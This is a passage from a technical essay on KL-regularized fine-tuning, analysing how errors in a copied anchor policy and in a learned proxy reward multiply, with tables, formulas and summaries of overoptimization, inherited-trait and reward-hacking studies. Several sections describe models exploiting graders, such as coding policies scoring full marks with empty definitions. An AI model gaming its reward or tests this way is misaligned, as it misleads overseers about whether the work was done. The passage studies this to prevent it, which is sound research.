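Here the trusted policy is whatever the teacher imitates. The last two terms are the student's error in copying the teacher and the teacher's error in copying the trusted policy, and the fine-tuning penalty includes neither. Comparing the student with its teacher can reveal only the first of these errors.

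The next table adds a teacher to the earlier example of an unwanted action whose reward is 10 higher than that of the alternatives, at λ = 1.

| Anchor | Anchor's probability for the action | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| Teacher | 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| Student | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

The teacher overestimates the probability by a factor of 100, and the student's estimate is 10 times the teacher's, so the student overestimates it by a factor of 1,000. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, as might happen if a student failed to learn one of its teacher's rare mistakes.

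The longest chain of copies so far suggests that an inherited trait can fade but persist through many copies. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favour owls, then passed the trait through ten successive students using only number sequences. Each student was a fresh copy of the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untrained base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Without the system prompt used in their training, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still shifted in the direction associated with the trait.

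Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable number sequences, so the rates may not be typical. Starting each student from the base model may also have slowed any build-up of errors. They tracked only one harmless trait and did not measure the new errors each copy introduced.

None of these studies measured the full sequence from a known trusted policy to a teacher, a student and a policy tuned against that student. Tiapkin and colleagues had an oracle but stopped before reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues continued to reinforcement learning but measured accuracy, not distance from a trusted source. Tang and Yen came closest by further training their students on preferences for safer behaviour, which made the students more cautious overall. But the student of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than a student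 of the unmodified model after the same training. This is evidence that one inherited tendency can persist through a later stage of training, but it does not show how the errors of several copies combine under a reward. Adding a reward and a KL penalty to the oracle experiment would measure that directly.

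## How anchor error combines with reward error

Either a flawed reward or a flawed anchor can spoil fine-tuning on its own. When both are flawed, their effects multiply, so two errors that would each do modest harm alone can together ruin a policy. The best-known experiments on flawed rewards could not show this because they did not measure the anchor's errors.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimized harder against a flawed proxy. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels.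 They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against each proxy.

They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d = √KL(tuned||starting policy), the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d),

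reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later. For best-of-n, halving β doubles d at the peak, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

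Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, with the policy halting sooner on the same curve of gold reward against divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

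Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Once K exceeds log M, a larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 10%.

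The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got better results by penalizing large gradients than by penalizing KL divergence, with learned rewards and on mathematics tasks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a wrong proxy can move the policy but does not correct the proxy.

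By contrast, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a clear benefit from a KL penalty on coding tasks whose grader could give full marks to an empty definition. Without regularization, the model exploited the grader in up to 49.8% of its answers. A penalty towards the initial model's default behaviour suppressed the exploit while keeping the gains in accuracy. This kind of exploit is a distinct behaviour that the initial model rarely shows, which may be why the penalty helped more here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

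None of these curves separates reward error from anchor error. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the fine-tuned copy, not from the demonstrators. Some of the decline in gold reward could therefore come from behaviour that the copy allowed but the demonstrators would not have. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the Mixtral teacher learned to send empty messages. They suggest that permissive copies help explain why policies with high proxy reward and low true reward are only a moderate KL divergence from the copy.

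### Two errors that multiply

Call the policy tuned on the true reward, with the trusted policy as its anchor, the ideal policy. Dividing the closed-form solution for the actual tuned policy by the one for the ideal policy, and taking logarithms, gives

log(tuned(a)/ideal(a)) = log(copy(a)/trusted(a)) + (proxy(a) − true(a))/λ + constant,

where the constant is the same for every action. The anchor error and the reward error add on a logarithmic scale, so their effects on probabilities multiply. At λ = 1, a copy that gives an action 1,000 times too much probability distorts the result as much as a proxy that overrates the action by ln 1,000, or 6.9. Raising λ shrinks the reward term but leaves the anchor term as it was.

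Suppose the trusted policy takes an ordinary action 90% of the time, a better one 10% of the time and a harmful one once in a million decisions. The copy's probabilities are 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%, so it has both missing and excess probability. The true rewards are 0, 2 and −5. The flawed proxy is right about the first two actions but scores the harmful one at 8. These are the results at λ = 1:

| Reward | Anchor | Better action | Harmful action | Average true reward |
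|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Trusted policy | 45.1% | Almost never | 0.90 |
| Flawed | Trusted policy | 45.0% | 0.18% | 0.89 |
| Accurate | Copy | 7.0% | Almost never | 0.14 |
| Flawed | Copy | 1.8% | 73.7% | −3.65 |

The flawed reward alone causes a loss of about 0.01, because the trusted policy hardly ever takes the harmful action. The copy alone causes a loss of 0.76, almost all of it from underweighting the better action, since an accurate reward suppresses the harmful one. Together they cause a loss of 4.55, about six times the sum of the separate losses, and leave the policy far worse than the untuned trusted policy, which averages 0.20. The final policy is only 4.5 nats from the copy but 9.6 nats from the trusted policy.

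A large enough reward error can produce a bad policy even when the anchor is an accurate copy, as in the earlier example. The two errors can also cancel, as when the proxy reward underrates an action that the copy overweights.

Changing the penalty's strength does not solve the problem in the last row of the table. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that with a poor reference policy, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy reward.

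### Why the errors tend to coincide

In RLHF, reward errors are more likely to affect the actions that the copy overweights because the reward model learns from comparisons of the copy's own responses. If the errors were random, few would affect those actions. The theoretical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes explicit the mismatch between the reference policy's responses, on which it measures the reward model's error, and the tuned policy's responses, which the reward model later scores.

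Excess probability is often spread thinly over many odd responses, so labellers seldom see any particular one. For example, if the copy gives a harmful response with probability 0.1% on only one prompt in a thousand, a dataset of 100,000 pairs (200,000 responses) will contain an average of 0.2 examples of it. The reward model's score for that response is then an extrapolation, and if the score happens to be high, fine-tuning will make the response more likely.

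If the copy instead shows a fault on every prompt, at the same 0.1%, labellers would see about 200 examples, perhaps enough for the reward model to learn to score it lower. Sampling comparisons from the copy therefore gives some protection against its common faults. Comparisons between pieces of human writing would give less, because they would not contain the copy's faults.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this shift between the two sets of responses. Its method periodically retrains the reward model during fine-tuning, giving more weight to examples that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot add responses that were never sampled, so it helps least with the rarest excess behaviour.

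### The first effect of tuning

A short calculation gives the effect of a weak reward signal on any quantity g that depends on the action, such as its length, its true reward or the error in its score. Let r be the proxy reward and t = 1/λ. Under the closed-form solution, the average of g is

E_t[g] = Σ anchor(a)·g(a)·exp(t·r(a)) / Σ anchor(a)·exp(t·r(a)).

Differentiating with respect to t gives

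E_t[g·r] − E_t[g]·E_t[r],

which is the covariance of g and r under the policy tuned at that strength. At t = 0 this policy is the anchor. So when λ is large,

E_tuned[g] ≈ E_anchor[g] + Cov_anchor(g, r)/λ.

Tuning first increases whatever goes together with high proxy reward in the anchor's own behaviour.

When g is the reward error (proxy minus true), the formula gives the rate at which the proxy begins to overstate the true reward. In the three-action example, that rate is about 0.0001/λ with the trusted policy as anchor and 0.10/λ with the copy, a thousand times faster with the same reward model. When g is the true reward, the rate is +0.36/λ with the trusted policy and −0.0004/λ with the copy, so the true reward starts to fall immediately with the copy. When g is log(copy/trusted), the formula gives the rate at which the gap between the penalty and the real distance from the trusted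 policy starts to change.

The formula also accounts for the square root in the overoptimization curves. For small changes, KL(tuned||anchor) is about Var_anchor(r)/(2λ²). Substituting this for λ gives

gain in true reward ≈ ρ·σ·√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the anchor, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. As λ falls further, the covariance under the current tuned policy replaces the one under the anchor. The true reward peaks when that covariance reaches zero, which corresponds to the top of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, provided training stays close to the closed-form solution.

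The first-order estimate can be badly wrong when tuning is strong. At λ = 1 in the example, it predicts that the proxy overstates the copy-anchored policy's true reward by 0.12 on average. The actual figure is 9.6, because the exponential weight on the harmful action grows much faster than linearly.

Covariance depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly but scores them almost equally, tuning improves the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested this by training one 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little did worse than some less accurate ones. The spread is measured on the initial policy's responses, so a reward model that works well with one copy may work poorly with another.

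### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty of any strength can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If such errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the anchor, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the anchor arbitrarily close to zero.

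The proof takes the responses that score above a high threshold T and raises their total probability to c/T. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the divergence is roughly

(c/T)·log[(c/T)/P(r > T)],

where P(r > T) is the anchor's probability of a score above T. Suppose P(r > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, with c = 10 and T = 10,000. The tuned policy produces a very high-scoring response once in a thousand attempts, which raises the average reward by about 15 for 0.02 nats. With T at a million, the same gain takes only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, P(r > x) = e⁻ˣ, a gain of 10 by this method would take about 10 nats.

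If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in its average over the anchor's shrinks to zero as the divergence does. A policy can then have an enormous proxy reward and satisfy a very strict KL limit, yet be no more useful than the anchor. In the closed-form solution, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every λ, so no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues point out that training need not find a policy whose high proxy reward brings no added usefulness, since many other policies also score highly.

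Their theorem holds for whichever anchor the penalty uses, so in RLHF it applies to the tail under the copy. Tail weight depends on both the reward and the anchor. If the trusted policy never writes the responses with extreme errors, the proxy can be light-tailed under that policy and still heavy-tailed under a copy that gives those responses some probability. Checking the proxy on human writing would not detect the heavy tail.

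Light-tailed error is safer but does not guarantee a higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward rises without limit as λ goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give a counterexample in which it fails. The true reward is a standard normal variable, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all the responses with extremely high proxy scores are mediocre ones with a large error, so selecting for the proxy brings the average true reward back to 0. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

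To see how heavy the tails are, they tested two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by Llama-7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of responses used the best sequence they found, divergence would rise by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so worse cases may exist. A bounded reward removes the problem, but it can misrepresent goals whose real payoffs are heavy-tailed, such as trading profits.

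### Rewards that correlate under the anchor

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In one example, self-driving cars help manage traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short journeys. Average speed is correlated with short journeys in ordinary driving, but an optimized car stops on the entry ramp and blocks everyone behind it so that traffic on the main road keeps moving quickly.

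They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and both standard deviations are under that policy. The χ² divergence is the average, over the state–action pairs that the tuned policy visits, of

(tuned frequency/reference frequency) − 1.

The tuned policy must visit only pairs that the reference policy can also visit. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. The theorem also suggests a penalty strength based on ρ.

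When the reference policy is a copy, every quantity in the bound refers to the copy. The theorem can guarantee an improvement over the copy but not over the trusted policy, and the correlation must be measured on the copy's behaviour, not the trusted policy's. In the three-action example, the flawed proxy has a correlation of 0.9998 with the true reward under the trusted policy but −0.005 under the copy, so it does not meet the definition of a proxy when the copy is the anchor.

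Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL because χ² grows in proportion to the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. Raising the harmful action from 0.1% to 73.7% contributes 4.9 nats to the KL divergence and about 540 to χ². χ² therefore penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily, but it is also more sensitive to errors in the anchor. With the trusted policy as the reference, the harmful action's χ² term would be about 540,000. If a copy underweights a useful action by a factor of ten, that action's χ² term is ten times too large.

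They also measure the divergence over visited states, since small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. They prove that, in general, no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. For a language model writing a single response, measuring divergence over actions is equivalent to measuring it over visited states.

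Four of their five reference policies were copies. They cloned three for the experiments, and the fourth was a supervised fine-tuned language model. The table gives median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | Reference policy | Reference alone | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
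| Traffic | Clone of a standard model of human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Clone of hand-written and real government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | Clone of an insulin controller | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Supervised fine-tuned model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

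Every unpenalized policy ended up worse than its reference, while policies trained with the χ² penalty on visited pairs improved on theirs in all five tasks. Anchoring to a copy can therefore prevent severe reward hacking. The scores for each kind of penalty are from the strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers could not observe directly. KL was also less reliable than χ² for the language model. Across five runs, its win rate against the reference ranged from 12% to 54%, compared with 52% to 54% for χ².

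These experiments do not show how much harm the cloning errors caused, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not also run them with the original controllers as anchors. They could have done so for traffic and glucose, where the originals are programs that anyone can run. Their method estimates χ² by training a network to distinguish the states and actions visited by the tuned policy from those visited by the reference policy. This requires only samples, so the original controller's runs could have replaced the clone's.

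### Experiments that vary the anchor

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how accurately the anchor copies a known trusted policy while holding a learned reward model fixed. Researchers would need to train the reward model on a single set of comparisons, because sampling new comparisons from each copy would also change the reward model.

In an earlier experiment that comes fairly close, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Both policies had learned from the same demonstrations, and the larger was presumably the better copy. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. This is weak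 evidence that a better copy doesn't reduce overoptimization, because the experiment used only two policy sizes and no KL penalty, and nobody measured either copy's errors.

In the closest recent work, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) varied the starting policy. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions to a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. They then ran the same reinforcement learning from many checkpoints of that supervised training, up to the 1,600th. They tested generalization by changing the values of the face cards.

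Accuracy on the changed game peaked early in supervised training and then declined, even though the loss on held-out problems from the original game kept falling. Reinforcement learning recovered some of it, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and rarely beat the early peak. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the mix of rewards. Training worked when the starting model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems and so had both successes and failures to learn from.

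The starting copy therefore affects the outcome even when the reward stays the same, and its held-out loss can be a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. But the experiment used a program that checked answers as the reward, and its stated training objective had no penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, so it did not test whether a learned reward model's errors do more damage when the anchor is a worse copy.

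## How strong the regularization should be

A copy's errors can justify either a weaker or a stronger penalty. If the reward is accurate and the copy underweights good actions, a small λ lets the reward restore them. If the reward is flawed and the copy allows actions that the trusted policy avoids, a large λ keeps those actions rare. The rules in the next three subsections follow from the closed-form solution by arithmetic and are not published results, except for one theorem from *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023).

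### Why a worse copy can call for a weaker penalty

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and suppose that training maximizes J(π) − λ·KL(π||copy) exactly. The tuned policy then scores at least as high on this objective as the trusted policy does:

J(tuned) − λ·KL(tuned||copy) ≥ J(trusted) − λ·KL(trusted||copy).

KL(tuned||copy) is never negative, so

J(tuned) ≥ J(trusted) − λ·KL(trusted||copy).

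The tuned policy therefore earns at most λ·KL(trusted||copy) less than the trusted policy. For the earlier copy that takes an action 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, so the shortfall in reward is at most 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.037 at λ = 0.1. A copy with four times the divergence needs a quarter of the λ for the same guarantee. Long episodes also need a smaller λ, because the divergence adds up over steps. If it reaches 10 nats over a response, λ must be 0.01 or less to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1.

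The guarantee depends on KL(demonstrator ‖ anchor), the divergence that cloning minimizes. The guarantee therefore weakens much more when the anchor gives an action too little probability than when it gives one too much. This asymmetry is reasonable when the reward is accurate, because tuning then makes bad actions rarer anyway.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a similar argument for a learner that clones near-optimal demonstrators and then practises in the environment. Let C be an upper limit on KL(trusted||copy) over an episode, ε_E the demonstrators' shortfall from the best possible reward, and ε_RL the learner's shortfall on the penalized objective. The theorem is

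J(best) − J(tuned) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λ·C,

and the paper sets λ = ε_RL/C, so that the copy's errors add no more to the limit than imperfect optimization does.

An even smaller λ would tighten this limit but slow learning. The paper's algorithm needs a number of practice episodes proportional to 1/(λ·ε_RL), because a strong penalty leaves less to learn. With finitely many states and actions, the limit C falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore allow a larger λ, and doubling N roughly halves the practice needed.

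The paper's formula for C is too loose to use directly. With 50 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, it gives about 437 nats at 95% confidence, although the divergence of the paper's copy could never exceed about 92. That copy adds one to the count of every action, so its probabilities are

copy(a|s) = (N(s,a) + 1)/(N(s) + A),

where A is the number of actions. This keeps KL(trusted||copy) finite, but it also creates excess probability. After 1,000 visits to a state with four actions, an action that the demonstrators never took has a probability of 1/1,004, or about 0.1%. An accurate reward makes this harmless, whereas a flawed one raised an action with about that probability to 96% in the earlier example.

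The paper also covers rewards learned from people's comparisons of the clone's own episodes, as in RLHF. With enough demonstrations and comparisons, the same rule for λ works without extra pessimism about the reward, because λ can be large enough to keep the policy close to the episodes that people compared. The proof assumes that people's choices depend on total reward in a known way, and it requires many demonstrations. If the demonstrator were deterministic, the clone would already be nearly optimal, so the result matters mainly for demonstrators who act partly at random and are not quite optimal.

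### Why an unwanted action can call for a stronger penalty

Now suppose that the copy gives an unwanted action probability ε, and that a flawed proxy scores it Δ higher than every other action. After tuning, the action's share is

ε·exp(Δ/λ) / (ε·exp(Δ/λ) + 1 − ε).

This stays at or below a chosen limit δ only if

λ ≥ Δ / ln[δ(1 − ε)/(ε(1 − δ))].

The next table gives the smallest suitable λ for Δ = 10.

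| Copy's probability for the unwanted action | λ for a share of at most 1% | λ for a share of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If ε ≥ δ, no λ is enough, because the copy already takes the action at least as often as the limit allows, and any positive Δ makes the action more common.

The required λ is proportional to Δ but depends only on the logarithm of ε. Halving the proxy's advantage for the action always halves λ. Reducing the copy's probability of the action tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, also roughly halves λ.

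A rare good action requires a smaller λ. Suppose that on another prompt the copy gives a good action a probability of 0.0001, and its reward is 2 higher than the alternatives. For the action to reach a probability of 10%, λ must be below about 0.29. At that setting, an unwanted action with ε = 0.001 and Δ = 10 would get almost all the probability on its prompt. At λ = 4.3, which holds the unwanted action to 1%, the good action stays below 0.02%, so no single λ works for both prompts.

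Part of this conflict comes from errors in the copy. If the trusted policy takes the good action 10% of the time, an accurate copy would start at 10%, and every λ would meet the target.

### Balancing the two errors

A rough formula can combine the two considerations. Let C be the cloning error, KL(trusted||copy), and let V be the covariance under the copy between the proxy reward and its error, where the error is proxy minus true reward. Applied to the proxy, the two-line argument limits the loss of proxy reward to λC. The covariance formula adds that tuning inflates the average error by about V/λ. The tuned policy's loss of true reward relative to the trusted policy is therefore at most about

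λC + V/λ,

plus the difference in average reward error between the copy and the trusted policy, which does not depend on λ. If V is positive, the sum is smallest at

λ = √(V/C).

With V = 0.005, this gives λ = 0.32 for C = 0.05 and λ = 0.16 for C = 0.2. A copy with four times the cloning error needs half the λ if V stays the same. But a copy with more excess probability often has a larger V too, which raises λ. Developers usually watch the loss on held-out demonstrations, which reflects C but gives almost no information about V. To estimate V, they need true scores, such as careful human ratings, for a sample of the copy's own responses.

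The formula fails when λ is small, because V/λ is only a first-order approximation. It also fails when reward errors are rare and large, even at moderate λ. In the earlier three-action example with a flawed reward, C is 0.145 and V is 0.104, so the formula recommends λ = 0.84. At that setting, the tuned policy takes the harmful action 92% of the time and its average true reward is −4.6. Every finite λ here leaves the policy worse than the copy, so it would be better not to tune at all.

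Setting λ = √(V/C) can also make the penalty too strong. The two-line argument drops the term λ·KL(tuned||copy), which counts in the tuned policy's favour and is about σ²/(2λ), where σ² is the variance of the proxy reward. When σ²/2 is larger than V, as it is for a mostly accurate reward, including the term favours a smaller λ.

### Theory that takes the anchor as given

Recent theory on KL-regularized learning does not settle the choice of λ, because it treats the reference policy as known. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among K actions. The learner's regret is its total shortfall on the penalized objective over T decisions. If λ is above √(K/T), the regret grows only as (K/λ)·log²T. Below that threshold, it grows roughly as √(KT), as it does without a penalty. For 10 actions and 100,000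 decisions, the threshold is 0.01.

Low regret of this kind means the learner soon comes close to the closed-form policy. If the anchor is a copy, that policy contains all the copy's errors, and none of them count as regret. Ji and colleagues also point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalized objective might not have the best possible regret on reward alone.

A larger λ makes learning easier partly by moving the target closer to the anchor. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) proves that when a learner can sample any transition, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is proportional to 1/(ε·max(ε, λ)). But Liu also proves that the anchor is within H³/(8λ) of the best penalized value, where H is roughly the number of steps that matter. With H = 10 and λ = 1,250, using the anchor unchanged therefore gets within 0.1 of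 that value without any data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) similarly warns that in offline learning, making λ proportional to H² would control an exponential factor in its guarantee but also change the objective.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for models too simple to represent the true rewards or values. It takes the reference policy as given, so its analysis covers errors in those models but not in the anchor. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* is more useful for choosing λ because it compares the tuned policy with the best policy on reward alone, so its result includes the copy's error.

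### Sweeps judged by true outcomes

Developers usually train with several values of λ and compare the results. They need to compare them on a true outcome, measured on cases not used in training. They cannot use the average proxy reward because, under the closed-form solution, it never falls as λ decreases.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep of this kind in *GAW-PO* with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO's parameter β corresponds to λ. They started from a 7-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned model, tried seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002.

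Their own version of DPO worked best with a much weaker penalty. Standard DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, including correct ones. Their version reduces this effect for tokens whose training signal resembles that of preferred responses. Its average score rose from 42.0 at β = 0.1 to 47.8 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty they tried. The strong penalty that standard DPO needed apparently limited damage from another part of the training method. A λ that works well in one method can therefore be at least ten times too large for another, even with the same anchor and data. However, the benchmarks measure ability and might not reveal a rare behaviour that the trusted policy avoids.

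Results are similar for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising the penalty weight to 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) raised the weight to 0.1 when training a model to prove theorems. This stopped the model from getting worse at finding at least one correct proof in many attempts, but it barely improved on its starting point. The paper attributes this to training still failing to make rare correct proofs more common. A strong penalty can preserve the variety of the anchor's answers without correcting its missing probability.

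### Using the trusted policy's own actions

Another held-out test measures how well the tuned policy predicts the trusted policy's actions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this test in chess and Go. Cloned models play worse than the people they imitate in both games and in Diplomacy, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes. Jacob and colleagues added a short search for strong moves, with the clone as its anchor. At a fixed amount of search, the penalty's strength is proportional to a setting called c_puct. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly.

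| Players | Clone alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search with an intermediate penalty predicted human moves better than the clone did, and the best penalty was weaker for stronger chess players. The gains were about one percentage point or less, but the standard errors were only about 0.1. The search also made the models stronger, and with some settings they won more than 90% of games against the clone while still predicting human moves better. Optimizing a reward can therefore move a policy closer to the people it is meant to resemble, if they are pursuing the same reward.

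The closed-form solution suggests why there is a peak. (It applies only loosely to this search, which uses the KL divergence in the other direction.) As 1/λ increases, the average log probability that the tuned policy gives to the trusted policy's actions changes at the rate

E_trusted[r] − E_tuned[r].

Weakening the regularization makes the tuned policy better at predicting the trusted policy as long as the trusted policy earns more proxy reward on average. Prediction is best when the two earn the same. Developers who want to reproduce the trusted policy can therefore choose the λ at which the tuned policy's average proxy reward matches that of held-out demonstrations.

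In the three-action example with an accurate reward, this rule gives λ = 0.83 and restores the better action from 1% to its original 10%. With the flawed reward, it gives λ = 2.65, and the harmful action rises from 0.1% to 2%, although the trusted policy takes it once in a million decisions. Held-out predictions still improve because the better action also becomes more common. Like the cloning loss, this test detects missing probability well but excess probability poorly.

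### Letting the strength vary by state

One λ for every state is a compromise when the copy is accurate in some states and poor in others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) vary the strength for robots that learn with occasional human help. They fit a Gaussian to the human's actions and require

distance between the policy's action and the human's mean action ≤ κ·σ(s),

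where σ(s) is the fitted standard deviation in state s and κ is a constant. A separate network learns a penalty weight for each state, which rises where the policy breaks the limit and falls where it stays within it. The policy must follow the human closely when the human acts consistently, such as when picking up an object, and has more freedom during precise steps where the human's actions vary.

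If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ and their means are κσ apart, the KL divergence between them is κ²/2. The limit therefore gives every state the same KL budget, which is 2 nats if κ = 2. On real robots, the method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time taken by HIL-SERL, a leading alternative. HIL-SERL has no such limit, so this comparison does not show whether one fixed λ would have worked as well.

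The approach relies on σ(s) being realistic. Rudner and colleagues found that a neural-network copy's standard deviation can collapse in states far from its training data, which would make the limit strictest where the copy is least reliable. A large σ(s) can also mean that people disagree about which action to take, rather than that the copy has too little data.

For language models, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* multiplies each token's penalty by

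(1 − entropy/maximum entropy)^k,

where the entropy is that of the pretrained model's next-token distribution and k is a constant. If the model is split evenly between two characters out of 20, the multiplier is 0.77 for k = 1 and 0.07 for k = 10. In the paper's test, a model pretrained to add numbers of up to seven digits had to learn to add eight-digit ones. With the ordinary penalty, its probability of making the right choice at a few decisive tokens often fell back to where it had started. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high. But a model that puts 99.9% of its probability on a wrong character still gets almost the full penalty, even for k = 10.

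Other methods vary the strength in different ways:

- *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) changes it with the model's uncertainty about each token, in order to restore correct tokens that the reference policy has almost lost.
- *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each position in a response its own β, which divides the KL divergence unevenly among the tokens.
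- *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) works on offline reinforcement learning. It lowers the strength in states where the policy already gives the recorded actions enough probability, and raises it where the policy does not.

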